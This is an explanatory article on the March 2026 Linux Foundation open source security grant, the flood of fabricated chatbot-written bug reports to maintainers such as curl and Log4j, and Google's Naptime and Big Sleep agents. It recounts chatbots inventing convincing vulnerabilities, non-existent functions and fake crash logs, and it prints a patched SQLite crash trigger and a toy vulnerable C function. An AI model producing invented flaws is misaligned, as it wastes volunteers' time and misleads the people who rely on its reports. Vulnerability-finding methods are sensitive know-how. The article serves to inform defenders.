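# AI vulnerability-finding tools, fabricated bug reports and the overload of open source maintainers behind the March 2026 Linux Foundation grant

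## The March 2026 grant and how vulnerability reports reach maintainers

On 17 March 2026 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts Linux, Kubernetes and many other open source projects, announced $12.5 million in grants for open source security. Anyone may read, reuse and change the code of open source software, and nearly every commercial program contains some of it. The money came from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which build or sell AI systems. Such systems had made it easy to search code for security flaws and to write convincing reports of flaws that do not exist. Both real and false reports go to maintainers, the people who review changes to a project and take responsibility for its releases, often without pay.

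The Linux Foundation (2026) said the reason for the grant was an "unprecedented influx of security findings", many of them from automated systems, which maintainers lack the resources and tools to handle. A finding is a claim by a tool or a person to have found a flaw, before anyone has checked it. The announcement does not separate true findings from false ones.

Two bodies within the foundation manage the money. Alpha-Omega is a grant-maker that Google, Microsoft and AWS have backed for four years. "Alpha" stands for the few most critical projects, and "Omega" for what Google's Eric Brewer, in OpenSSF's launch announcement, called the long tail of important software. In 2025, according to Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI*, it paid out over $7 million. About half went to security engineers at large open source foundations, and most of the rest to security audits and package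 registries, the servers from which developers download libraries. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) is an industry membership organisation, with 117 members in 2025, that runs working groups, free courses and shared tools. OpenSSF (2026) put its own technical grants at a little over $660,000 for the year. The $12.5 million is large compared with those budgets, but small for the amount of software it should help protect.

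Alpha-Omega wants to bring AI security tools to at least 10,000 critical projects before attackers can widely get the same capabilities. It also wants at least 100,000 maintainers to know about such tools and be able to use them. Dividing the grant evenly among 10,000 projects would give each one $1,250, which buys very little of an engineer's time, so the plan has to rely on shared tools and training. Alpha-Omega emphasizes finding and fixing real flaws. It mentions "AI slop", the popular name for fabricated reports and other machine-made junk, only as something that good tools should reduce. OpenSSF instead emphasized helping maintainers with the reports they already have. AWS promised tools to validate and fix legitimate vulnerabilities and to filter out poor submissions.

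The March statements left much about the grant's terms unclear. AWS put its share at $2.5 million, and no other donor gave a figure that month. Google's statement, *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2026), counted five donors instead of seven by grouping GitHub with its owner, Microsoft, and DeepMind with Google. Five equal shares would be exactly $2.5 million each. Three weeks later, *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) mentioned a $2.5 million donation from Anthropic to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, the two bodies receiving the grant, without specifying whether it was part of the March total. An equal split is therefore a reasonable guess, but none of the March statements confirms it. The announcement also included no list of recipients, no timetable and no breakdown of the money between Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. In it, the Linux kernel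 maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman warned that grants alone would not solve the problem. The $5.5 million in funding and cloud credits that GitHub announced the same day, in *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, is separate money for its own programme.

### One report, from inbox to release

An invented case shows the burden the grant is meant to relieve. Two volunteers maintain Calread, a library that several mail programs use to read calendar files. A stranger writes to them that a calendar file with a very long time-zone name makes Calread write past the end of the memory it has set aside.

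That is a bug, a defect that makes a program do something its developers did not intend. Most bugs are only annoying. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to harm the program's users, and this one may qualify because anyone can e-mail a calendar file to anyone else. The file might only crash the recipient's mail program or, in a bad case, let the sender run code on the recipient's computer. Security people usually score this difference in severity from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker can reach the flaw and what the attacker gains, and the stranger proposes 9.8 for this bug.

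The message is a private report. Ordinary bugs go on a project's public tracker, where anyone can help, but a public description of a vulnerability would show attackers how to exploit it before a fix exists. Projects therefore take these reports through a security email address or a private form, such as the one built into GitHub. The drawback is that only the few people with access to the private channel can work on the reports. At Calread, two people have access.

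One of the two, Ines, starts triage by checking whether the finding is real, whether it is a vulnerability, and how urgent it is. The stranger has attached a reproducer, a small calendar file that should trigger the flaw. She runs it and nothing happens. The report may be false, or the error may cause no visible failure on her computer, so she rebuilds the library with a memory checker switched on. When she runs the file again, the checker flags the bad write, confirming the bug. She still has to find out which releases contain it, whether the mail programs shorten long names before passing them to Calread (one of the three does), and whether somebody has already reported it.

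Ines can't trust the reproducer without checking it, especially if a chatbot wrote it. In the bug reports that *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) examined, maintainers rejected 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers, against 5.14% of the others. They still did not reject most of the AI-generated ones, so discarding all AI-generated reproducers unread would lose good evidence.

The fix is a three-line length check, but the work around it takes up the weekend. Ines writes a test so that the flaw cannot return unnoticed, her colleague reviews the change, and the two of them adapt the fix to an older version that people still use. They settle on a severity of 7.5 and request a CVE, the public identifier for a known vulnerability, from an organisation authorised to assign one. With a CVE number, a bank and a Linux distributor can be sure they are talking about the same flaw. Ines also drafts an advisory,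 a short public notice of which versions are vulnerable, how severe the flaw is, and which release fixes it.

Under coordinated disclosure, the stranger who found the flaw tells the maintainer privately and publishes only after a fix is out or a deadline, commonly 90 days, has passed. That is generous for a single flaw, but a project with forty open reports has forty deadlines running at once. On release day, the new version, the advisory and the CVE entry come out together. The mail programs that use Calread then have to adopt the new version before attackers can work out the flaw from the advisory.

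If Calread had a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people who report valid vulnerabilities, it would now pay the stranger. Companies such as HackerOne run platforms that provide the submission form and private message thread and handle the payments. A project can use such a platform without paying reporters, as curl, a widely used data transfer tool, did after it ended its bounty in January 2026.

The next week Ines receives another report, longer and better formatted. It describes a memory error in the code for repeating events, quotes the faulty function and includes a crash log. She can't find the function in any release, but people sometimes work from modified copies, so she asks about it. The reply is four polite paragraphs about a different function. She closes the report after two hours of triage that produced nothing. The genuine report also took time to triage, and then a weekend, but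 it made her users safer.

### Why maintainers' time runs short

Many widely used projects depend on small teams or on one person, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Maintainer Month 2026* (2026). Security is only part of their job, as they also review code changes, sort ordinary bug reports, coach newcomers and publish releases. In Tidelift's mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers, summarised in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*, 60% were unpaid. Tidelift's business is paying maintainers, so it had an interest in that result, though the share was the same in its survey the year before. Maintainers who are paid spend more time on security, according to Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*. A commercial security team can budget for triage, but *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that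 in many open source projects, maintainers do this work at night and on weekends.

More volunteers would be of limited help, because anyone who triages private reports has to know the code well and be trusted with unpublished vulnerabilities. Projects have reason to extend that trust slowly. In 2024, developers discovered that a helpful newcomer to xz, a compression tool, had spent about two years earning a maintainer's position and then used it to plant a back door.

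The best-known estimate of the load on maintainers comes from Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, published on 10 March 2026, a week before the grant. Robinson estimated that before the surge, a popular project received two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. Now some projects get hundreds at once. Robinson estimated that each report takes two to eight hours of work, time that nobody has set aside.

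Those figures imply that a popular project used to spend between 4 and 24 hours a week on security reports. A hundred reports arriving at once would need 200 to 800 hours, or five to twenty full working weeks. These are round numbers from one person, Robinson, who works for a body that now manages part of the grant. They also combine reports that can be dismissed in ten minutes with reports that need a real investigation. But the estimates would have to be far too high for two volunteers to be able to handle a hundred reports.

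Robinson also told Axios that many people who now submit reports can't answer a maintainer's follow-up questions, which suggests that an AI tool found the supposed flaw, or that an AI agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps, using other software) sent the report by itself. The reporter used to be a second expert who helped the maintainer understand the flaw and often fix it. Without that help, the maintainer has to do all of the work, which takes more hours.

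Some of the checking can happen before a report reaches maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked private reports for six projects. That still leaves about 16 for each project. Even at Robinson's lowest rate, which seems fair for reports already checked, they would take about 33 hours.

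### Two pressures under one word

Press coverage of the grant mostly focused on low-quality AI-generated bug reports, or "slop". ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports* presented the money as an attempt to eliminate them, and the standfirst of The Stack's *7 tech companies worth trillions pledge $12.5m to open source security* described maintainers as buried in "AI-generated bug report slop". ITPro quoted an AWS post in which Mark Ryland, a security director at the company, said many reports were of very low quality. The article left out his comment in the same post that AI-generated bug reports are "invaluable for improving supply chain security".

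It's FOSS's *AI Companies Put $12.5M Into Open Source Security* said that the tools produce both legitimate and hallucinated findings, but called the whole problem slop. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Invest $12.5 Million in Open Source Security* did not use the word "slop" and stayed close to the foundation's description. The week before, Axios had run an article with a headline about spam. Most of it concerned worthless reports, but it also warned that AI models were getting better at finding real flaws, which could add to maintainers' workload.

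Heise's *AI Slop vs. Open Source* described a different problem, a flood of AI-written pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, usually public, and the announcement does not mention them. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, reported in Zorz's (2026) *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, respondents estimated that about one pull request in four was low-quality, AI-generated work. Carter, in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, adds that 64% of maintainers on large projects said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened their reviews. Pull requests compete with security reports for maintainers' time, but they carry no disclosure deadline and seldom any bounty, and figures about them do not directly measure how many security reports are false.

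Even when pull requests are set aside, the term "slop" obscures the difference between fabricated reports and real findings that arrive faster than anyone can fix them. Fabricated reports waste triage time, and a project can discourage them or filter them out. Filtering doesn't solve the problem of too many real findings, which require people to write, review and release fixes. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* calls the slop framing incomplete largely for this reason. A single project can face both problems at once. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reported a talk from early 2026 in which curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described a slew of low-quality reports but also AI tools that had found flaws other tools missed.

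A measure against one pressure can make the other worse. A project that rejects every report a chatbot has touched will miss some real vulnerabilities, and a programme that gives AI bug-finders to 10,000 projects will produce more real findings for the same maintainers to handle. What the grant should fund therefore depends on which of three views of the overload is right. One is that fabricated reports cause it, because plausible reports took almost no effort to write with a chatbot while bounties still offered money for any that happened to be right. Another is that AI bug-finding helps defenders on balance, because maintainers who hear about a flaw first can fix it before an attacker uses it. The third is that there are too few people to fix the flaws, so maintainers would fall further behind each month even if every report were accurate.

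## The view that fabricated reports and bounty money cause the overload

Daniel Stenberg has argued for this view in detail, mostly from the reports curl receives. Before chatbots, he argues, a person who sent a security report had usually spent hours on it, and that effort kept the number of reports down. A chatbot removes the sender's effort, but the maintainer still has to do as much work as before to handle the report. Stenberg has always been more confident that chatbots cause the overload than that bounty money does, and the evidence from other projects mostly supports him.

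### Why a chatbot finds a flaw on request

In RedMonk's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, Stenberg says a typical fabricated report starts when someone asks ChatGPT to point out the security problem in curl, make it sound horrible and write at least 400 lines. The request assumes that there is a problem. A language model produces a likely continuation of its input, and after a request like that, a description of a vulnerability is much more likely than an admission that there is none. The chatbot can write a complete and fluent description without compiling or running curl, so the vulnerability it describes may not exist.

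A fabricated report looks credible because real security reports follow a fairly fixed pattern (affected version, steps to reproduce, crash log, suggested fix), and a model trained on many of them can fill in that pattern for a flaw that doesn't exist. Source code also contains calls that look dangerous out of context. Programming guides warn against the C function strcpy because it copies text without checking that it fits in the destination, but a given call is harmless if the surrounding code has already checked the length. *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, a public list Stenberg keeps under his username, bagder, had 36 fabricated reports by November 2025, five of them with strcpy in the title. CyberInsider gives a Python example in which somebody reported a weakness in the obsolete encryption protocol SSLv2, although the code in question was there to switch SSLv2 off.

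Curl received its first invented reports in late 2023. Stenberg described two of them in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. In one, a user claimed that details of an unpublished curl vulnerability had leaked onto the internet, and said they had learned this from Google's chatbot Bard. Bard's answer had mixed up details of older flaws, and Stenberg closed the report quickly. The other arrived on the morning of 28 December and described a buffer overflow (a write past the end of reserved memory) in curl's WebSocket code. The report was in good English and proposed a fix, and its sender had a decent reputation on HackerOne. Nineteen minutes after his first reply, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the overflow. He asked where it was, got several more invented answers, and gave up on the report that afternoon.

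He concluded that "better crap is worse". A maintainer can dismiss a crude false report in a few minutes but has to disprove a polished one. A failed reproducer doesn't prove the report false, since the one for Calread's real flaw also did nothing at first, and checking further takes time.

Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report to curl occupies three or four of the security team's seven members, for 30 minutes to three hours each. Stenberg works on curl full time and has time for this, but some of his colleagues may have only three hours a week for the project, so a single false report can use up all the time a volunteer has that week. The project received eight such reports in the week before he wrote.

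### The HTTP/3 report of May 2025

Stenberg's favourite example is a report about HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that browsers and web servers use to exchange data. HTTP/3 carries many streams of data over one connection. On 4 May 2025 the HackerOne user evilginx (2025) told the curl project, in *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, that a hostile server could make streams 3 and 7 depend on each other. This loop would supposedly corrupt curl's memory and might let the attacker run code on the user's machine.

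evilginx supplied nearly everything a maintainer would normally have to ask for. There was a patch for aioquic, a real Python library that handles HTTP/3, to make it send the loop. There was code for the hostile server and a script to start it and point curl at it. Then came commands for GDB, a debugger that lets a developer stop a program and inspect its memory, along with the crash those commands would reveal. evilginx even threw in a rule for detecting the attack on a network.

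The debugger commands stop the program at a function named ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame. No such function exists, though the name is plausible because ngtcp2 is a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3. The crash appears under the heading "Expected Output", and one processor register is full of 41s, the code for the letter A. Attackers often fill a buffer with As, so a register full of 41s is a typical sign of a successful overflow. Stenberg's slides for the talk that Brockmeier reported list the function, the debugger session, the crash and the register contents as lies.

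A few of the clues require no knowledge of curl. The patch gives the file versions it applies to as 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a, whereas real version hashes look random. The hostile server triggers the bug by sending the words TRIGGER_MEMORY_CORRUPTION, and nobody filled in the "Prepared by" line. Someone who already suspects a fake can spot these easily, but a maintainer who expects good faith is more likely to try the patch, see it fail and look for the right version of aioquic. Brockmeier reported that Stenberg told his audience he had still been inexperienced with such reports and had wasted far too much time on this one.

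Harry Sintonen, a security researcher who has found many real flaws in curl, also debunked the report. According to CyberInsider, he said the same account appeared to be sending similar reports to other organisations and sometimes getting paid, because a small payout can cost a company less than an expert's time. CyberInsider doesn't name any organisation that paid. If Sintonen is right, the bounty problem is worse than people submitting guesses in the hope that one is real, because invented flaws can earn money too. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report as "not applicable", but evilginx avoided the penalty by closing the report first.

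People often ask Stenberg how he recognises a chatbot's work. His slides list these signs:

- a very polite tone, often with an apology at the start
- perfect English without typos
- A Title With Capitals Like This One
- long dashes, emoji and far too many bullet points
- great length in the very first message
- when he asks a question, more apologies, another overlong answer and a drift into some other subject

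By then, Stenberg says, the human is only copying text between him and the chatbot. Long reports are a burden even when they have some merit. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, mentioned a 736-line report that could have been 20 lines. He said in his talk that he has started asking senders to explain their finding again in ten lines or fewer.

All of these signs are in the prose and suggest that a chatbot wrote the report, but a chatbot can also write up a real flaw. Stenberg conceded in January 2024 that people with weak English have good reason to use one, and he told RedMonk that detecting AI is irrelevant because the problem is junk reports, whoever or whatever wrote them. A better test is whether the function named in the report exists and the crash it describes happens, though checking this is the slow part of reviewing a report.

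### Curl's bounty from 2019 to January 2026

Curl started its bounty in April 2019 and paid the first rewards from donations. The Internet Bug Bounty, an outside fund, later covered the rewards and gave the project an extra 20%. Brockmeier reports rewards of $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg said the top prize is why every report now arrives labeled "critical".

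*curl bug-bounty stats* reports 73 confirmed vulnerabilities after five and a half years of the program, three of them high severity and none critical. The average award was $1,220. Only 27 people received any of the $84,260 paid out, and Sintonen earned $29,620 of it. The average payout across all 477 reports was about $177. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer can expect far less than that, but if the report took two minutes to produce, even a very small chance of $500 may seem worth it.

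For years the bounty programme was good value for curl, and Stenberg called it "an absolute and undisputed success". Its confirmation rate, the share of submitted reports that curl accepts as vulnerabilities, was about 15%. In April 2025 the rate over the bounty's whole life was still 15%, as curl had confirmed 78 of 520 reports. Stenberg, posting as bagder, had marked 11 of the 520 as AI slop.

Reports to curl rose from 86 in 2024 to 181 in 2025, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 2, 2026*, and he estimated that fewer than 5% of the 2025 reports were real vulnerabilities, down from the usual 15%. At the usual rate, the 2024 reports would have contained about 13 real vulnerabilities, compared with at most 9 in 2025 by his estimate. The number of other reports rose from roughly 73 to more than 170.

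It is much less clear how many of those 170 were fabricated. In July 2025 Stenberg put AI slop at about 20% of submissions and valid reports at about 5%, which leaves three quarters that were neither. Some of these described real defects that don't endanger users, which his statistics list as "informative". Others were what he called "human slop", though AI was often suspected. By February 2026 he gave a range of 30% to 70% for slop in his slides and noted that the exact rate was hard to assess.

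Bad reports were also common before 2025. In the bounty's first five and a half years, 65% of reports did not identify a bug of any kind. Many people reported that curl's website exposed information, although the whole site is in a public repository. But most of the bad reports took only a few minutes to reject. Bad reports had always outnumbered good ones, so if fabrication overloaded curl in 2025, it was mainly because of the time each report took.

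Stenberg tried several remedies before giving up on the bounty. In May 2025, within two days of the HTTP/3 report, he announced a compulsory question about AI use and instant bans for slop, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The question worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting they had used AI. Anyone he banned could open a new account the next day, with no reputation to lose. Publicly ridiculing the worst offenders helped a little, but it also led to a long argument with one of them, who accused him of having "ruined their professional life". Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, thought the accusation was exaggerated, since nobody knew the person's real name, but he admitted that the culprit might be a teenager who had made one mistake.

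Others suggested charging reporters a fee that curl would refund for genuine reports. Stenberg found this rather hostile for a project that wants anyone to be able to report a problem. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the money.

In August, Stenberg (2025), in *A future off HackerOne?*, proposed moving to GitHub's reporting form, then dropping the bounty if that didn't help, then perhaps asking for a contract or a deposit. He didn't expect dropping the bounty to change much. He thought AI marketing had misled many senders into believing they were helping, and that others wanted a curl CVE on their CV, which they could get without a bounty.

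The curl team received nine reports during Christmas week, one of them real. In January, seven arrived within sixteen hours, and after much work the team found some real bugs among them but no vulnerabilities. By 16 January, curl had received twenty reports since the start of the year.

Curl's bug bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. In its document on the decision, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". In his closing post, Stenberg blamed AI slop, but also worse work by humans and reporters who argued endlessly for their findings and never helped fix anything.

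### What one real vulnerability costs in triage

When the confirmation rate falls from 15% to 5%, the number of reports a project goes through to find one real vulnerability rises from about 7 to 20. Multiplying that number by the hours each report takes gives a rough estimate of the triage time per real vulnerability. Robinson estimated two to eight hours per report in Axios, and Stenberg's figures for his team (three or four people spending 30 minutes to three hours each) work out at 1.5 to 12.

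| | 15% confirmed | 5% confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per real vulnerability | about 7 | 20 |
| Hours, using Robinson's estimate | 13 to 53 | 40 to 160 |
| Hours, using Stenberg's estimate | 10 to 80 | 30 to 240 |

The row with Robinson's hours is only an illustration, because it combines his estimate for open source in general with curl's confirmation rates. Stenberg's row avoids that problem, but his hours are also loose guesses. They are not obviously too high, since security leaders at large companies told HackerOne (2026) that validating one critical finding takes 30 hours on average, though a large company probably has more systems to check and more people to consult.

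Both rows use the same checking time per report, but reports almost certainly took less time to check in 2020 than in 2025, given how quickly Stenberg used to dismiss bad ones. The true increase was therefore probably larger than the threefold one in the table. On the other hand, the calculation counts only reports of vulnerabilities as useful. Of the first 477 reports, 92 described ordinary bugs worth fixing, and if those count too, about one report in three was useful.

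Curl can also handle this work more easily than most projects. It has a full-time lead developer and a security team of seven, which typically sent a first response within an hour in the bounty's early years. Most open source projects have one maintainer. At the top of Robinson's range, a lone volunteer with three hours a week would need a year to review the 20 reports that contain one real flaw.

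### Whether other projects had the same flood

HackerOne's comparison showed report volume flat or slightly down at the programming language Ruby, the web framework Rails and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. All three also pay bounties, and the same free chatbots were available to people reporting bugs there. This is evidence against the view that chatbots and bounty money were enough to cause the flood of reports at curl. Something else about curl must have attracted people, perhaps its fame and the value of a curl CVE on a CV. Stenberg said in his talk that he didn't know why curl was a bigger target than others.

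Mozilla had a similar experience with Firefox, a well-known target. In July 2025 it said it was rejecting five or six reports a month as invalid, less than 10% of the total, and that the figure was steady, according to *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties*. Stenberg was getting five or six bad reports a week that same month.

But Node.js then received more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, which was more than its team could handle, according to its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). Briefly's *Understanding Node.js' New Signal Requirement for Security Reports* puts the usual number at six or seven a month. The Node.js team also wrote that low-quality reports had been increasing for years. HackerOne's comparison counts reports but doesn't measure their quality, so quality could have been falling at Node.js for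 some time while the volume stayed flat.

Log4j, a logging library for Java programs, fits the view better. Volunteers maintain it, and its bounty on the YesWeHack platform offers up to €10,000. ppkarwasz (2026), in *Addressing AI-slop in security reports*, counted 32 reports from July 2024 to November 2025, which led to three published vulnerabilities. The rate then rose from about two reports a month to about seventeen, with 17 in December, 20 in January and 13 in February. The recent reports were overwhelmingly AI-generated, and perhaps one in twenty described even a minor real issue. At Robinson's two to eight hours each, those 50 reports would have taken the volunteers 100 to 400 hours in three months. Over the same period, Log4j's users filed only about 20 ordinary bug reports.

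Curl, Node.js and Log4j all saw their reports surge in the same few weeks, on two different platforms. Log4j had already been offering bounties for well over a year and curl for more than six years, so the bounties can't explain the timing of the surge. A change in the tools is a more likely explanation. Axios pointed to OpenClaw, an open source agent that lets almost anyone search projects for bugs and submit reports automatically. People may still have chosen which projects to target with their agents based on the bounties.

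The best test of whether bounty money causes the flood would be a project that has never paid bounties. An audience member at Stenberg's talk said that their project had no bounty but had seen such reports increase by 600%, and asked what they could do without a bounty to end. This is a single remark about an unnamed project, and it gives no starting figure, so the increase could have been from one report to seven. Still, it counts against the idea that a flood of reports needs bounty money.

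Bugcrowd and HackerOne, which both handle reports for many bug bounty programmes, describe the rise in reports differently. The number of reports submitted to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and most were false, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. In the same article, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, described a recent rise in "higher quality" AI-assisted submissions and warned companies against dismissing AI-generated reports outright. Both companies sell tools for sorting reports, so neither has much reason to play down the volume.

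The most detailed count from outside bug bounty programs comes from Python. hugovk (2026), in *Security*, counted the reports Python's security team received through GitHub: 18 in the second half of 2024, 41 in 2025 and 175 in roughly the first half of 2026. Part of the rise may come from the team asking people to use GitHub instead of email, but that can't be the main reason because email discussions also rose in 2026.

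Much of the increase in reports to Python probably wasn't fabrication, although it resembled curl's flood of 2025 on a larger scale. The team closed many of the reports as neither security problems nor bugs, but Python's published vulnerabilities were also rising steeply, from just over 20 in 2025 to being on course for about 65 in 2026. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) included Python among more than twenty projects whose developers had told him they were getting more reports than ever, most of them good, as curl had been since March. He wrote that slop was no longer a problem for curl, whose confirmation rate was back at 15% or 16%, and that the overload was about to get worse.

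## How Google's Big Sleep and CodeMender find and fix flaws

Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google uses to look for vulnerabilities, has to run a program and make it crash before its finding counts. The sender of the HTTP/3 report didn't have to run curl, so the report could describe a crash that never happened. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software, built Big Sleep with DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory.

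### An agent with a debugger

Big Sleep grew out of an earlier Project Zero system called Naptime (Glazunov and Brand, 2024), which gives a language model the tools a human researcher would use. With a code browser, the model can look up any function and everywhere the program uses it. It can run Python scripts, for example to build an input file with exactly the right bytes, and use a debugger to watch the program handle that input. The researchers compile the program with AddressSanitizer, a memory checker like the one Ines used on Calread, so that a bad write causes a crash.

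The model works in a loop. It reads some code, guesses what might be wrong, builds an input to test the guess, runs the program and uses the result to improve the guess. It reports success through a reporting tool, and separate software checks whether the program really crashes. The model can also end an attempt without success. Glazunov and Brand found that a model was bad at pursuing several ideas within one attempt, so they ran many independent attempts instead.

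They tested this on CyberSecEval 2, Meta's set of small programs with planted flaws. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, scored 0.02 out of 1 on the buffer overflow tests when it had to answer at once without tools. Twenty tries raised that to 0.20. With Naptime's tools, it scored 0.71 on a single try and 1.00 with ten, so the tools helped much more than the extra tries did. The gain was smaller on a harder set of tests, from 0.32 to 0.55 over twenty tries, after the researchers removed an accidental shortcut. Small test programs are much easier than real software, because the model knows there is a flaw and doesn't have to work out where to look. In June 2024, Project Zero still thought such tools needed substantial progress before they would matter in its daily work.

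### Variant analysis and the first SQLite find

Variant analysis is the search for flaws similar to a known one. A developer who forgets a check in one function has often forgotten it in a similar one, and attackers regularly exploit these remaining flaws after the original has been fixed. Google Project Zero argued in its November 2024 account of Big Sleep that language models are better suited to variant analysis than to an open-ended search for vulnerabilities in a large program. An earlier fix gives the model a place to start and an example of the mistake, while in an open-ended search it has to decide where to look, what kind of mistake to expect and when to stop.

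The team tried this on SQLite, a small database engine built into many applications. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code and threw out the trivial ones. For each remaining change, they gave the agent the developer's description and the changed lines, then asked it to look for related problems in the current code. The agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro.

One of these changes concerned how SQLite plans a query with several conditions. The agent thought two of the planning functions might mishandle some conditions. It adapted and ran a test that came with the change, but the test needed a module called tcl, which this copy of SQLite lacked. The agent read the error message, searched the code for a substitute and chose generate_series, a built-in feature that produces a list of numbers that a query can treat as a table. A few steps later, SQLite crashed, though in a different function from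 the ones the agent had suspected.

SQLite numbers the columns of a table from zero and uses −1 as a special value for the row's own identifier. The function that crashed, seriesBestIndex, subtracts 1 from the column number and uses the result as a position in a short array. It did not allow for the special value, so a condition on the row identifier gave position −2, which is before the start of the array. Once the agent had seen the crash, it worked this out and reduced the trigger to one line:

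`SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;`

The test copy stopped at an assertion, a check that developers include in test builds to catch impossible values. Released versions leave assertions out, so the program would keep running. In Project Zero's tests, it then overwrote part of a pointer that it uses moments later, which an attacker could probably exploit. This kind of flaw is called a stack buffer underflow because the program writes below the start of a buffer on the stack, its working memory.

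Project Zero reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the flaw reached an official release. Press coverage that dates the tools' first real finds to 2025 is therefore a few months late. Project Zero believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. It chose SQLite because another team's AI system had found a less serious bug there earlier that year.

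The find is weaker evidence for variant analysis than it may seem, because the bug was only loosely related to the change the agent started from. The change mostly led the agent to the right part of the code. The account also describes one successful run without giving how many runs found nothing.

### Why fuzzing had missed it

SQLite had been through years of fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. Fuzzing missed the bug partly because of how the tests were set up. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open source projects, tested a build of SQLite without generate_series. Another fuzzing setup contained a version of the function from before the bug. A third could have reached the bug, but apparently few people used it.

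Project Zero then tried to find the bug with AFL, a popular fuzzer, on the same program it had given the agent. The sample inputs included the words generate_series and rowid. After 150 CPU-hours, AFL had not found the bug. Most fuzzers keep an input if it makes the program run code that earlier inputs did not reach, then change it slightly and try again. That was little help here because a harmless query runs nearly the same code as one that triggers the bug. Much of AFL's work on database queries is also wasted, because SQLite rejects most of the randomly changed queries as invalid.

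The team thought at the time that a fuzzer built specially for SQLite would probably have been at least as effective as its agent.

### Three methods on one piece of code

An invented function from Calread shows how the methods differ. It counts how many events fall on each day of the week:

```c
void count_event(const char *day, int totals[7]) {
    char name[16];
    if (strlen(day) >= sizeof name) return;
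    strcpy(name, day);
    int n = day_number(name); /* 0-6, -1 for "FLOATING", -2 if unknown */
    if (n == -2) return;
    totals[n]++;
}
```

A "FLOATING" event has no fixed day, so n is −1 and the last line writes to memory just before the array, much as SQLite did.

A rule-based scanner compares code with a list of risky patterns without running it. It would probably flag strcpy, although the line above already ensures that the text fits. It would not flag the last line, which looks wrong only to someone who knows what day_number can return. More elaborate scanners follow values from one function into another and could catch the error, but they usually raise more false alarms. Scanners are cheap to run, though, and give the same answer every time.

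A fuzzer would send count_event millions of strings. Nearly all would be unknown names, for which the function returns early and harmlessly. If day_number compares whole words at once, the fuzzer can't detect that "FLOATIN" is close. There are about 209 billion combinations of eight capital letters, so at 10,000 a second it would take about four months on average to hit the right one. If the sample files included a floating event, it would take less than a second. A fuzzer's success depends heavily on such preparation, but each crash comes with an input that proves the flaw. Glazunov and Brand cite this precision as a major reason fuzzing is more widely used than scanning.

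An agent like Big Sleep can read the comment, notice that the function handles −2 but not −1, and write a calendar file with a floating event to test the code. If the agent has misread the code, nothing crashes and it has nothing to report. The method combines an understanding of the code's purpose with the kind of proof a fuzzer provides, which is an input that causes a crash.

It also costs more per attempt than either of the others, and the same model can miss a flaw in one run and find it in the next. Google's Chrome security team scans the same code several times partly for this reason, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). The team still finds fuzzing especially good at catching bugs that arise when distant parts of a program interact or when several unrelated operations must coincide.

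Many serious flaws never cause a crash. In May 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) described one that Google's threat analysts had linked to attackers using AI. A developer had written a mistaken assumption about trust into the code, which ran as written. Language models are good at spotting such mistakes because they can compare what the code does with what its developer seems to have intended. Because no crash confirms these flaws, an agent needs other proof, such as a working attack. Without such proof, the maintainer receives a plausible written argument and has to check it by hand, as Stenberg did with curl's reports.

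### The SQLite flaw of 2025 and the batches that followed

In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another flaw in SQLite, CVE-2025-6965. In *A summer of security*, Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, called the flaw critical and "known only to threat actors". He said Google had predicted that attackers were about to use it and had stopped them. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attack in this way.

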